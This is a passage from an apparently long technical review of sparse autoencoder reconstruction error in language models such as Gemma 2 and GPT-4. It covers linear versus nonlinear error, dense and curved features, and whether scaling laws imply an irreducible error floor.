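### Predicting the size of the error

The simplest test concerns only how large the error is. For each SAE, they looked for a vector a whose product with the activation comes close to the squared length of the error:

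a · x ≈ ‖error(x)‖²

They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. For most SAEs, R² was between 0.70 and 0.95, with lower values in the first and last few layers. The length of the activation and the model's loss on the token were much worse predictors. The token's identity was also much worse, except in the first few layers, where it worked better than the activation.

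Missing features would explain such high scores. Suppose the dictionary lacks two on-off features with strengths 2 and 3, whose directions u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. When one or both are active, the error is 2u, 3v or 2u + 3v, and its squared length is 4, 9 or 13. The dot product of the activation with a = 2u + 3v gives exactly these values if all other features are perpendicular to u and v. The fit is worse if the strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, R² would be 9/11, or about 0.82, still in the observed range.

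### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues then predicted the whole error vector. They fitted a matrix B so that Bx comes as close as possible to error(x), and defined

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = error(x) − Bx

R² for the error vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as the SAE's width or L0 increased. Engels and colleagues summarize this by saying that about half of the error is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues warn that this R² is averaged over the vector's entries, so it can differ from the share of total variance explained. Suppose an error vector has two entries with variances of 9 and 1, and the matrix explains 20 percent of the larger variance and 80 percent of the smaller. The average R² is 0.5, but the matrix explains (1.8 + 0.8)/10, or 26 percent, of the total variance.

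A small example shows which mistakes produce linear error and which produce nonlinear error. Let x = pu + qv, where u and v are again perpendicular and p and q are the strengths of two features. If the dictionary has no atom for v, the error is qv. A matrix can compute this exactly by projecting x onto v, so the error is linear. Now suppose the dictionary has both atoms, but the encoder activates the latent for v only when q is above 1. The error is then qv when q is at most 1 and zero when q is larger. No matrix can reproduce this threshold, so part of the error is nonlinear, even though both features are ordinary directions.

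In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear error shrank as SAE width increased at a fixed L0, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern on individual tokens. The pattern was less clear in layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, where the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, though few SAEs were available for those layers.

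The nonlinear error fell when L0 increased, which suggests that the constant part comes from the limit on how many latents may be active. This is a simpler explanation than the one a limitivist could give, that the constant part is the remainder no larger vocabulary removes. In the example with u and v, suppose that the dictionary has both atoms but the SAE may use only one latent at a time. It keeps the stronger feature, and the weaker one becomes the error. This error is partly nonlinear, because it depends on a comparison between p and q. Adding atoms for other features does not reduce it, but allowing a second active latent removes it completely. The researcher chooses how many latents may be active, so an error of this kind is not a property of the network.

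Engels and colleagues also modelled the error as the sum of features the SAE has not learned, a dense part of the activation that no short sum of directions can capture, and mistakes that the SAE introduces. To test whether they could separate these parts, they used an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are sums of known atoms. They hid some of the atoms, added random noise to the activations to imitate the dense part, and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output.

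On this evidence, the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE. Calling the error "nonlinear" therefore does not mean that the network stores nonlinear features. But this conclusion depends on the artificial activations resembling real ones. When Engels and colleagues instead built activations from 100,000 random directions, the method failed even without added noise.

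### Tests of the two parts

Several further experiments tested whether the linear and nonlinear errors really differ. Engels and colleagues repeated the size prediction on each part and found the nonlinear error's size noticeably harder to predict. They could predict the squared length of the whole activation almost perfectly, as expected if activations are largely sums of separate features.

They then took one SAE for Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each error. The FVU was about 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used them to predict where the latents would be active. The latents trained on linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher. Both results suggest that the linear error contains more unlearned features, but the differences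 are small. The new SAE also left more than half of the linear error unexplained, which is a lot if that error consists mainly of unlearned features.

When the researchers added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately, it recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. This result doesn't show where either part comes from, because an SAE damages the network's predictions both when it gives a real feature the wrong strength and when it lacks the feature.

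Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear error with a better encoder. An SAE's encoder chooses its latents in a single step, and a more careful search might choose better ones from the same dictionary. They used gradient pursuit, which repeatedly adds the latent that most reduces the remaining error and readjusts the strengths of those already chosen. For each token, it chose as many latents as the SAE had used. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

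If the encoder caused most of the nonlinear error, gradient pursuit should have reduced it more. The remaining explanations are that the dictionary's directions are slightly wrong, that the limit on active latents is too tight, or that some of the nonlinear error comes from the network. Engels and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility, because the noise they added to the artificial activations had a small effect on the estimate of the SAE's mistakes.

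Finally, they tried to predict the error in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream one layer earlier. These predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The layer's own reconstruction, Sae(x), predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error.

The 50 percent figure partly results from how nonlinear error is defined. The nonlinear error is x − Sae(x) − Bx, which includes −Sae(x). Suppose activations are single numbers with a variance of 1, and an SAE outputs 0.8x + n, where n is random noise with a variance of 0.16. The error is 0.2x − n, the linear error is 0.2x, and the nonlinear error is −n. Predicting −n from the SAE's output gives an R² of 0.16/(0.64 + 0.16), or 0.2. So a fifth of the nonlinear error's variance is predictable, even though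 this error is noise that contains no information about the model.

### Possible causes and their signs

Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify them. Each proposed cause should leave a distinct sign.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| A weak encoder or shrunken latents | A better search lowers the error with the same dictionary, or rescaling the reconstruction does |
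| Features not yet learned | A linear map predicts the error, which shrinks when the dictionary gains the right atoms |
| Dense features | Some latents are active on a large share of tokens and return when researchers train a new SAE |
| Circular or curved features | Many atoms each cover a small range of one quantity |
| A training objective that ignores what the model uses | The size of the error is a poor guide to its effect on predictions |
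| Structure spread over several layers | Information from other layers predicts the error |

### Weak encoders and missing features

Shrinkage seems to explain little of the error. Reconstructions from the Gemma Scope SAEs are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but this need not mean that the latents are too small. An SAE that missed a perpendicular part with 19 percent of the squared length and reproduced the rest perfectly would also give a reconstruction 10 percent shorter, since √0.81 = 0.9. If the linear error were only shrinkage, it would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

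The encoder can still matter through its influence on training. In a standard SAE, a latent's value depends on the activation vector's length as well as its alignment with the latent's direction. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler replaced this rule with one that mostly ignores length. For Qwen3-8B, the old and new SAEs explained the same share of variance, about 77 percent, but a simple classifier's accuracy at recognizing a labelled concept from a single latent rose from 67 to 81 percent. The old SAE had used many latents to detect long activations. Its latents without a counterpart in the new SAE were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest.

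A weak encoder is a fault of the tool, so the error it causes is not evidence for the approximation thesis. The results from Qwen3-8B show that a dictionary can become much more conceptual while the error stays the same size. A constant error therefore does not show that researchers have reached the limit of what concepts can describe.

The best evidence on missing features comes from training SAEs on different text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions with answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at comparable L0. Their remaining error was also more purely nonlinear, in that a linear map could predict less of it. O'Neill and colleagues found little shrinkage in either set of SAEs, since the factor that would best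 rescale each reconstruction was close to 1.

The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear. Many of the Gemma Scope latents active on the same texts represented things like the words "a", "an" or "often". Because the model was the same in both cases, much of the linear error on medical text came from what Gemma Scope's general dictionary had failed to learn.

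This part of the error counts against inferring the thesis from SAE error. The missing items were concepts that doctors consciously use, and a better dictionary contained them, as a revisionist would expect. The comparison somewhat favours the medical SAEs, because their texts had a uniform format and a narrow subject. A dictionary that did as well on every subject might have to be too large to use, so hypothesis 8c could still be true.

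### Dense features

Some latents, called dense latents, are active on 10 to 50 percent of all tokens. They are hard to label from examples, and researchers suspected that training produced them by accident. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained an SAE, removed the directions of its dense latents from the activations and trained another SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

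The experiment shows that dense latents correspond to something in the network. They often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent cannot be negative and a quantity that varies both ways needs two. Sun and colleagues identified several kinds. Some measure the distance from the beginning of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others raise or lower the probability of all words that begin with a certain letter. A small group controls how spread out the model's predictions are. Removing one pair from this group made the predictions less spread out, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented a later normalisation step from adjusting to the change.

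Sparse dictionaries handle dense quantities badly. A latent that is active on 40 percent of tokens adds 0.4 to L0, as much as 400 latents each active on one token in a thousand. Leaving a dense quantity in the error may therefore give a lower training loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a related theoretical reason. Unless features are sparse enough, the encoder cannot fully separate them, and it reconstructs some too weakly and others not at all.

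Whether dense features support the thesis depends on what they represent. Speakers do not consciously track how many words have passed since the last full stop or adjust how evenly they spread their expectations over possible next words. If much of the dense error consists of such quantities, the network relies on information outside the conceptual level, as Smolensky predicted. But these quantities would also fit the revisionist's improved vocabulary, because researchers can describe them exactly in plain words.

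The latents that Sun and colleagues studied are in the dictionary, so they are not part of the error, but they suggest what the dense part of the error might contain. Engels and colleagues also allow for less structured possibilities, including random noise, which would support none of the views about concepts.

### Circular and curved features

An SAE assumes that each feature is a single direction. A separate study led by Engels (2025), described by Shi and colleagues, found that GPT-2 small represents the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circles. Mistral 7B does the same for days and months. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers replaced only the part of a layer's activation in the plane of the circle with the corresponding part from another prompt. This had most of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activation.

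GPT-2 small's circles for days and months may not be basic features of the network. The model correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, and nobody tested whether it uses the circles. Prieto and colleagues (2026) produced a similar circle by compressing twelve separate but correlated features, one for each month.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct points on a circle without error. For the seven days of the week, seven atoms, one pointing at each day, reproduce every day exactly with one active latent. For a quantity with many values, the error depends on how many latents may be active. Suppose the atoms are 20 degrees apart on the circle and the state lies halfway between two of them. Either atom alone, at its best strength, leaves an error of sin²(10°), or about 3 percent of the state's squared length. Using both reproduces the state exactly, because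 the two atoms point in different directions in the same plane as the state and it lies between them.

Bhalla and colleagues (2026), as reported by Shi and colleagues, tested five SAE designs on curved representations in Llama 3.1 8B. Explained variance kept rising as they allowed more atoms, even when the atoms far outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupies. Single atoms responded to parts of the curve. On the curve for years, most dictionaries had some atoms for particular decades and others for the last digit. Labelling these atoms one at a time would give a long list of fragments and could miss that they belong to a single quantity.

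Other shapes cause problems for particular SAE designs. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. TopK SAEs can handle concepts that differ in angle, but they work poorly if some concepts need more dimensions than others, because every input gets the same number of latents. In both artificial data and real activations, the SAEs missed concepts that broke these assumptions. SpaDE, a new design that allows for curved boundaries and for concepts that need different numbers of dimensions, recovered concepts that the others had missed.

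Circular and curved features are evidence against the idea that every concept is a single direction, an idea Smolensky never relied on. "Day of the week" and "year" are ordinary concepts whether a network stores them as points on a circle or as separate directions. Reconstruction errors caused by such features are therefore mostly a reason to use a different kind of dictionary.

A feature that lies in no small flat subspace would be a harder case. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found such features in small recurrent networks and described them as onion-like. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied similar networks, trained to copy or reverse six numbers. In some of these networks, linear classifiers could not read every position. They then fitted sums of bindings between numbers and positions, the kind of symbolic structure that Smolensky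 proposed in 1990. These sums explained only 94 percent of the variance on average, but when they replaced the real states, the networks still gave the right answer 99.97 percent of the time. Features that are hard to read with linear classifiers can therefore have an almost exact symbolic description, and the variance that description misses can have almost no effect on the output.

### The training objective and other layers

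Because SAE training minimises squared distance, the error can include differences that have little effect on the model's output. For example, an SAE has to reproduce an activation's length to get a low squared error, but most transformer layers rescale their input before using it, so they respond mainly to its direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports that in Qwen3-8B, exchanging the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as exchanging their lengths, measured by KL divergence.

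Shi and colleagues report a related mismatch, in which only a small fraction of SAE atoms lined up with the directions that Gurnee and colleagues built from the sensitivity of a model's outputs. The other atoms mostly represented grammar and low-level bookkeeping. The SAEs may still have reconstructed the influential part, since a sum of several atoms can point in a direction that none of them has alone.

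An error caused by the objective says nothing about whether the thesis is true.

A feature could also develop over several layers, so that a dictionary for one layer captures only part of it. In a 2024 study that Shi and colleagues discuss, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary on many layers at once and found latents that contributed substantially to most of them. This result is consistent with features that extend across layers, but does not establish that the network shares its dimensions between features in this way. The finding that earlier components predict up to 14 percent of the nonlinear error is also consistent with such features.

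Structure across layers does not by itself create reconstruction error at any one layer. If a feature becomes gradually stronger from layer 5 to layer 15, it still has a direction and strength in layer 10, and a dictionary for that layer can contain the direction. A researcher who looks only at layer 10 may give the feature a misleading label, because they don't see how it develops. Structure across layers is not evidence for or against the approximation thesis.

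### Looking for combinations of concepts in the error

In Smolensky's coffee example, the sum of cup and coffee leaves out the contact between liquid and porcelain, which belongs to the combination. Finding much information of this kind in SAE error would support the thesis better than the size of the error does.

In the decomposition by Engels and colleagues, this information would appear in the linear error, because the contact feature is one of the six numbers in the state and a matrix can copy it directly into the prediction of the error. The linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, but the decomposition does not distinguish between a dictionary that gains missing simple concepts, such as mononucleosis, and one that gains separate atoms for combinations, such as "cup of coffee".

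Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, gave an SAE a way to represent combinations. In addition to the weighted sum of atoms, their decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of latents. With pairs only, it has the form

Sae(x) = b + Dz + Σ zᵢzⱼvᵢⱼ

where the vector vᵢⱼ says what to add when latents i and j are active together. In the coffee example, one such vector, pointing along the contact feature, would remove the error in the cup of coffee and add nothing for a can of coffee or an empty cup. To keep the number of parameters manageable, the pairs share a small set of directions instead of each having its own.

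They trained 12 pairs of SAEs, with and without the extra terms, on four models. The extra terms changed what the latents represented. A classifier recognizing a topic or language from a single latent scored about 8 percentage points higher on average when the SAE had the extra terms. In GPT-2, the terms combined a latent for "star" with one for "coffee" in texts about Starbucks. How strongly the terms combined two latents was almost unrelated to how often the two were active together (correlation 0.06). GPT-4o-mini rated how well 70,000 of the stronger pairs matched the combined meaning of their parts, and it scored 12 percent of them above 0.9.

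The extra terms lowered reconstruction error in only 3 of the 12 comparisons, left it the same in 2 and raised it in 7. Loss recovered changed by at most 0.003. If interactions between concepts made up much of the ordinary SAEs' error, terms designed to represent them should have reduced it. But the ordinary dictionaries may already have had atoms for common combinations such as Starbucks, in which case the extra terms only represented what those atoms already did. There may also have been too few shared directions to represent the rarer combinations. An SAE with extra terms can always match an ordinary one by setting them to zero, so the higher errors must come from training. Better training might find interactions that this study missed.

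Zhang and McCoy's experiments with sentences provide a cleaner test, because the concepts are known. Their sentences all had the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Zhang and McCoy built dictionaries with one atom for each word in each role and none for combinations of words, which makes 159 atoms for nearly 30,000 possible sentences. In three language models, these dictionaries explained between 98 and 99 percent of the variance at the full stop.

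A stricter version was less successful. It assumes that a word in a given role always contributes the same vector, either fully or not at all. A sum of these fixed vectors explained more than 90 percent of the variance in models trained to represent sentences, but Zhang and McCoy report only that it exceeded 60 percent in the language models. The dictionaries do better partly because they let the strength of each atom vary from sentence to sentence. Smolensky would expect this variation if a word's representation depends on the words around it. But 159 adjustable strengths can also fit variation unrelated to the words, and Zhang and McCoy suggest that the vector at a full stop may hold other information too.

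That other information had little effect on the task Zhang and McCoy tested. The models had to complete a passive version of the sentence, such as "the student will be seen by the", with the right occupation. At certain layers and positions, replacing one sentence's activation with another's changes the answer. Zhang and McCoy got nearly identical effects when they instead calculated the change from the difference between the two occupations, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models. In sentences this simple, a description that adds up words in their roles is accurate enough to predict the effect of changing one word.

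The dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied are the closest match to Smolensky's claims about context. Some pairs of opposite latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B are active on long stretches of text, and their meaning changes from one text to another. In an article about a casino, one latent of a pair was active on facts about the casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another article, one of the same two latents was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

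Sun and colleagues increased each latent in a pair separately and let the model continue the text. A language model judged which of the two topics each continuation favoured. It found 2 to 5 percent of the cases unclear when guided by examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when guided by examples from other texts. The model seems to use the direction as a label for whatever topic is current, though Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that it has a general meaning nobody has recognized.

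Here, one pattern stands for several concepts, the reverse of the coffee example, in which one concept has several patterns. Both cases rule out a one-to-one match between patterns and concepts. But the SAE reconstructs these directions, so they add nothing to its error, and the error can be small even where an atom's meaning depends heavily on context.

Context could also matter when latents act together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that earlier research on SAE reconstruction and latents did not test whether the effects of several latents on a model's behaviour combine in a simple way. If two latents each raise a word's score by 1 on their own but raise it by 3 together, separate descriptions of them miss a third of their joint effect. This could happen even with a dictionary that has no reconstruction error.

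None of these studies searches the error for combinations of latents. A researcher could do this by predicting the error from the active latents instead of from the activation. In the coffee example, the latents for cup and coffee predict the error perfectly if the predictor can multiply them, but not if it can only add them. The comparison would have to use pairs of latents that were active separately in the training texts but never together, so that the predictor could not memorize common phrases. Multiplication should then help only if the same kind of interaction recurs across many pairs, such as different liquids in different containers. Adding the predicted part of the error back to the reconstruction would show whether the later layers use it.

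## Whether larger dictionaries could remove the error

The dictionaries trained on medical text removed part of the error by supplying concepts that the general dictionary lacked. A revisionist would expect a large enough dictionary to remove the rest. Reaching zero error would support revisionism only if the dictionary met certain conditions, because every network has some dictionary with zero error.

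### Two dictionaries with no error

A sparse autoencoder can reach zero error if it allows as many active latents as the activation vector has dimensions. In Gemma 2 9B, each activation vector has 3,584 numbers. A dictionary could have two atoms for each number, one for positive values and one for negative, because latents cannot be negative. These 7,168 atoms would reproduce every activation exactly, with about 3,584 active each time, but they would only restate the original numbers.

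SAEs approach this solution gradually. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries with 256 active latents began to rely on latents that were active on a large share of tokens. With 512 active latents, they relied on such latents heavily, and removing a single latent no longer had a narrow, interpretable effect on the output.

The other way is to use one active latent and a separate atom for every activation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary of this kind would reconstruct everything while having no structure. With the starting values they use, an infinitely wide TopK SAE is optimal before it has seen any data. Zero error at unlimited width is therefore no evidence that concepts describe the network. A finite version would be no more useful. Gao and colleagues trained their largest GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens,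 so storing every activation would take 40 billion atoms, and the dictionary would still make errors on new text.

Limits on the number of active latents (L0), the dictionary's width, and what an atom may stand for rule out these solutions. The first two limits are numerical, so researchers can hold L0 at a small value, measure how the error falls as the dictionary grows, and see whether it gets close to zero before the dictionary becomes too large to use.

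### The scaling law and its floor

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

L is the fraction of variance unexplained, n is the width, and k is the number of active latents. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. A(k) sets its size, and the exponent α(k) sets how fast it shrinks. B(k) is the floor, the error that the formula predicts at unlimited width. The fitted values are

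A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)

α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For 50 active latents, this gives L = 1.68 n^(−0.18) + 0.19.

| Width, with 50 active latents | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 28.9% | 19.2% | 48.0% |
| 16.8 million | 8.2% | 19.2% | 27.4% |
| 1 trillion | 1.1% | 19.2% | 20.3% |

Halving the part of the error that shrinks with dictionary size takes about 46 times as many atoms. Allowing more active latents makes the error fall faster as the dictionary grows. It also slightly lowers the level at which the error stops falling, from 19.9 percent with 32 active latents to 17.7 percent with 128.

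If the reconstruction error has a floor, the loss increase probably has one too. When Gao and colleagues changed only the dictionary's width, the loss increase followed a power law in the squared error. Under that power law, if the squared error stopped falling at 19 percent, some loss increase would remain at any width.

But B(k) is an extrapolation to unlimited width, based on fitting a particular type of curve to SAEs of finite width. A floor makes sense for a language model's loss, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would have some loss. No such reason applies to an SAE, which receives the vector it has to reproduce. Gao and colleagues at first expected no floor, but added one because it made the fit substantially better.

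"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" suggests that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the least structured ones improves very slowly as the dictionary grows. As an extreme case, the paper reports SAEs trained on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. Their error fell with dictionary size with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations. At 0.04, halving the error takes 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as many atoms, so the error from such a component would look nearly constant over any range researchers can test.

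Two invented curves show how hard the difference is to detect. Let u be the width divided by 10,000. One curve has a floor of 15 percent:

0.15 + 0.25 u^(−0.21)

The other has no floor, but one of its two parts falls as slowly as the error on Gaussian noise:

0.15 u^(−0.30) + 0.25 u^(−0.04)

| Width | Curve with a floor | Curve without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 30.4% | 30.3% |
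| 1 million | 24.5% | 24.6% |
| 10 million | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| 1 trillion | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| Unlimited | 15% | 0% |

Between 10,000 and 10 million atoms, the curves never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. Small differences in how well each SAE trained could easily hide a gap of that size.

Wider dictionaries are harder to train, so the measured curve is least reliable at its wide end. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their dictionary of 16 million latents to convergence, so they left it out of the series of fully trained SAEs. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If that continued, a trillion latents would need about 1,300 times as many tokens as 16 million, or more than 50 trillion. The researchers also restrict the formula to small k because it fails for large k. With 10,000 active latents,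 it still predicts an error floor of 12 percent, although the true minimum is zero once the number of active latents matches the number of dimensions.

Not every fit to SAE error needs a floor. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs trained on embeddings, which here are single vectors that each summarise the abstract of a research paper. For astronomy papers and 16 active latents, the fitted error is 0.61 n^(−0.12), where n is the total number of latents. This goes to zero as n grows, but so slowly that removing the error may still be impractical. It would take about 3.5 million latents to reach 10 percent and about 750 trillion to reach 1 percent.

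Engels and colleagues made a similar extrapolation for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60. They fitted a power law with a constant to the total error and assumed that the nonlinear error would stay flat, as it had in the SAEs they tested. The fitted total levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain too. They also found that wide SAEs have high error on the same tokens as narrow ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well when the two differed more in width. Adding atoms therefore seems to shrink the error gradually on most tokens, rather than remove it completely on a few and leave the rest unchanged, perhaps because a typical token involves many missing features.

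Part of an error floor could also come from the encoder, which a wider dictionary does not make more powerful. Shi and colleagues compare ways of reading features back from a layer. For a single linear map to work for every combination of active features, the layer's dimensions must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once, while a search for the best sparse sum needs only roughly proportional growth. Ignoring constants, 3,584 dimensions would let a linear map handle about 60 active features. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, so it may choose the wrong latents even when the dictionary contains all the right atoms. The small gains from gradient pursuit suggest this is not yet the main problem, but it could become the main problem as dictionaries gain more similar atoms.

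### Tiling curves and surfaces

Curved features are another possible reason for slow improvement. Suppose that a feature's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and that the dictionary has n evenly spaced atoms, one of which may be active. The nearest atom is never more than an angle of π/n away. If the angle is θ, the best strength for that atom leaves a squared error of sin²θ, or about θ² for small angles. Averaging θ² between −π/n and π/n gives

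mean squared error ≈ (π/n)²/3

The error is about 5 percent with eight atoms and about 0.05 percent with 80. Adding more atoms can make the error arbitrarily small, but never zero.

With two active latents, four atoms pointing right, up, left and down are enough for zero error. A point 30 degrees above the right-hand direction is 0.87 of "right" plus 0.50 of "up", and every other point is a similar sum of two neighbouring atoms. Allowing a second active latent therefore removes the error, which no finite number of extra atoms could do with only one.

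Halving the spacing between atoms that tile a D-dimensional surface takes 2^D times as many atoms. With n atoms, the spacing therefore falls as n^(−1/D), and the squared error as n^(−2/D). This is the rate in Zador's theorem, a result about approximating a distribution with a finite number of points, which *Asymptotic quantization on Riemannian manifolds via covering growth estimates* (2024) discusses for curved spaces. Aydin (2025), in *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces*, notes that the error goes to zero as the number of points grows, so adding enough atoms can make the error from tiling a curved surface as small as desired.

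Cutting the squared error to a tenth requires 10^(D/2) times as many atoms, where D is the surface's dimension. That is 10 times as many for D = 2, 100,000 for D = 10, and 10 billion for D = 20. Several active latents reduce the number needed. If D + 1 nearby atoms surround a point, their sums can reach the flat patch between them, and the only remaining error is the distance from that patch to the curved surface. This distance shrinks with the square of the spacing between atoms, so the squared error falls as n^(−4/D) for n atoms. A tenfold cut then takes about 316 times as many atoms for D = 10 and 100,000 times as many for D = 20.

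The fitted exponent for GPT-4 with 50 active latents, 0.18, is consistent with two explanations. Tiling an 11-dimensional surface with one atom at a time would give an exponent of 2/11, which is about 0.18, and a long list of ordinary concepts can produce the same exponent.

### Common curves and rare concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled how an SAE would divide its atoms between curved features and simple on-off ones. In their model, feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs and has nᵢ atoms. Whenever it occurs, it adds a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ), which includes both the error and the penalty for active latents. Training then minimises

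Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where N is the width. This assumes that every atom serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space.

If all features are on-off, each needs one atom, so an SAE with N atoms learns the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the features left out contribute a loss that falls as N^(−α). With α = 0.18, this model produces the exponent of the GPT-4 SAEs without any curved features. The slow improvement would come from rare concepts not yet in the dictionary, which is the revisionist's explanation.

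Curved features change the result because extra atoms keep lowering their loss. Suppose that a curved feature occurs on 10 percent of tokens and that its loss with n atoms is n^(−β), with β = 0.1. If it already has 1,000 atoms, one more lowers its loss by about 0.1 × 1,000^(−1.1), or 0.00005, and lowers the average loss over all tokens by a tenth of that, or 0.000005. An atom for a new on-off feature lowers the average loss by roughly the feature's frequency. The SAE therefore lowers its loss more by adding an atom to the curved feature than by learning an on-off feature that occurs less than once in 200,000 tokens.

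Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a serious problem, assuming that every feature has the same kind of loss curve. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width, N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. One curved feature can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common feature was curved and the others were on-off, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

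An error that persisted for this reason would be weak evidence for limitivism, because the missing concepts would be ordinary ones that the dictionary had room for and that a different training objective could find.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial hollow spheres, whose points all lie at the same distance from the centre. For some of the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss did not level off until the SAE used at least 10,000 atoms, and β was about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. When the distance from the centre also varied, the loss levelled off after about two atoms per dimension, as in the circle with four atoms. Real features probably vary in strength, and the researchers regard this as the best argument against the problem occurring in real SAEs.

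They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. Atoms that tile a curve finely should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. But in the SAE they examined closely, all those neighbours were dead, meaning never active on 250 million tokens, whereas atoms that tile a curve should be active.

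Their estimates of α are less helpful. They found that latent frequencies in two Gemma Scope SAEs fell as rank to the power −0.57 and −0.74, and took this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative over the measured range. Rare features would then be common enough together that learning them would lower the loss more than tiling would. However, latent frequencies may differ from the frequencies of the network's own features.

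### Dimension, curvature and the geometric wall

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shape of the activations predicts how much an SAE improves with width. The study used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and fitted a separate scaling law to each layer.

The two most relevant measurements are of intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which activations vary locally, was estimated from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. Curvature was measured by comparing the share of variance outside the best flat patch through an activation's 30 nearest neighbours with the share for its 200 nearest. As the neighbourhood widens, this share hardly changes on a flat surface but grows on a curved one.

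Most layers had SAEs of only two common widths, too few to separate an error floor, which would remain at any width, from the exponent, which describes how quickly error falls as width increases. The researchers therefore fitted a law without a floor. Curvature alone accounted for 98 percent of the variance in the exponent across the layers of the 2B model and 93 percent in the 9B model. Error fell more slowly with width in layers with more curvature.

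Neighbouring layers are so similar that almost any smooth curve would fit them well. To allow for this, Zaher and colleagues hid whole blocks of layers, removed the layers next to each block, and predicted the exponents in the hidden blocks. Dimension and curvature together predicted them with an R² of 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger. Formulas based only on a layer's depth reached at most 0.18, and in the smaller model they all did worse than guessing the average. A relationship fitted to one model also predicted the exponents of the other.

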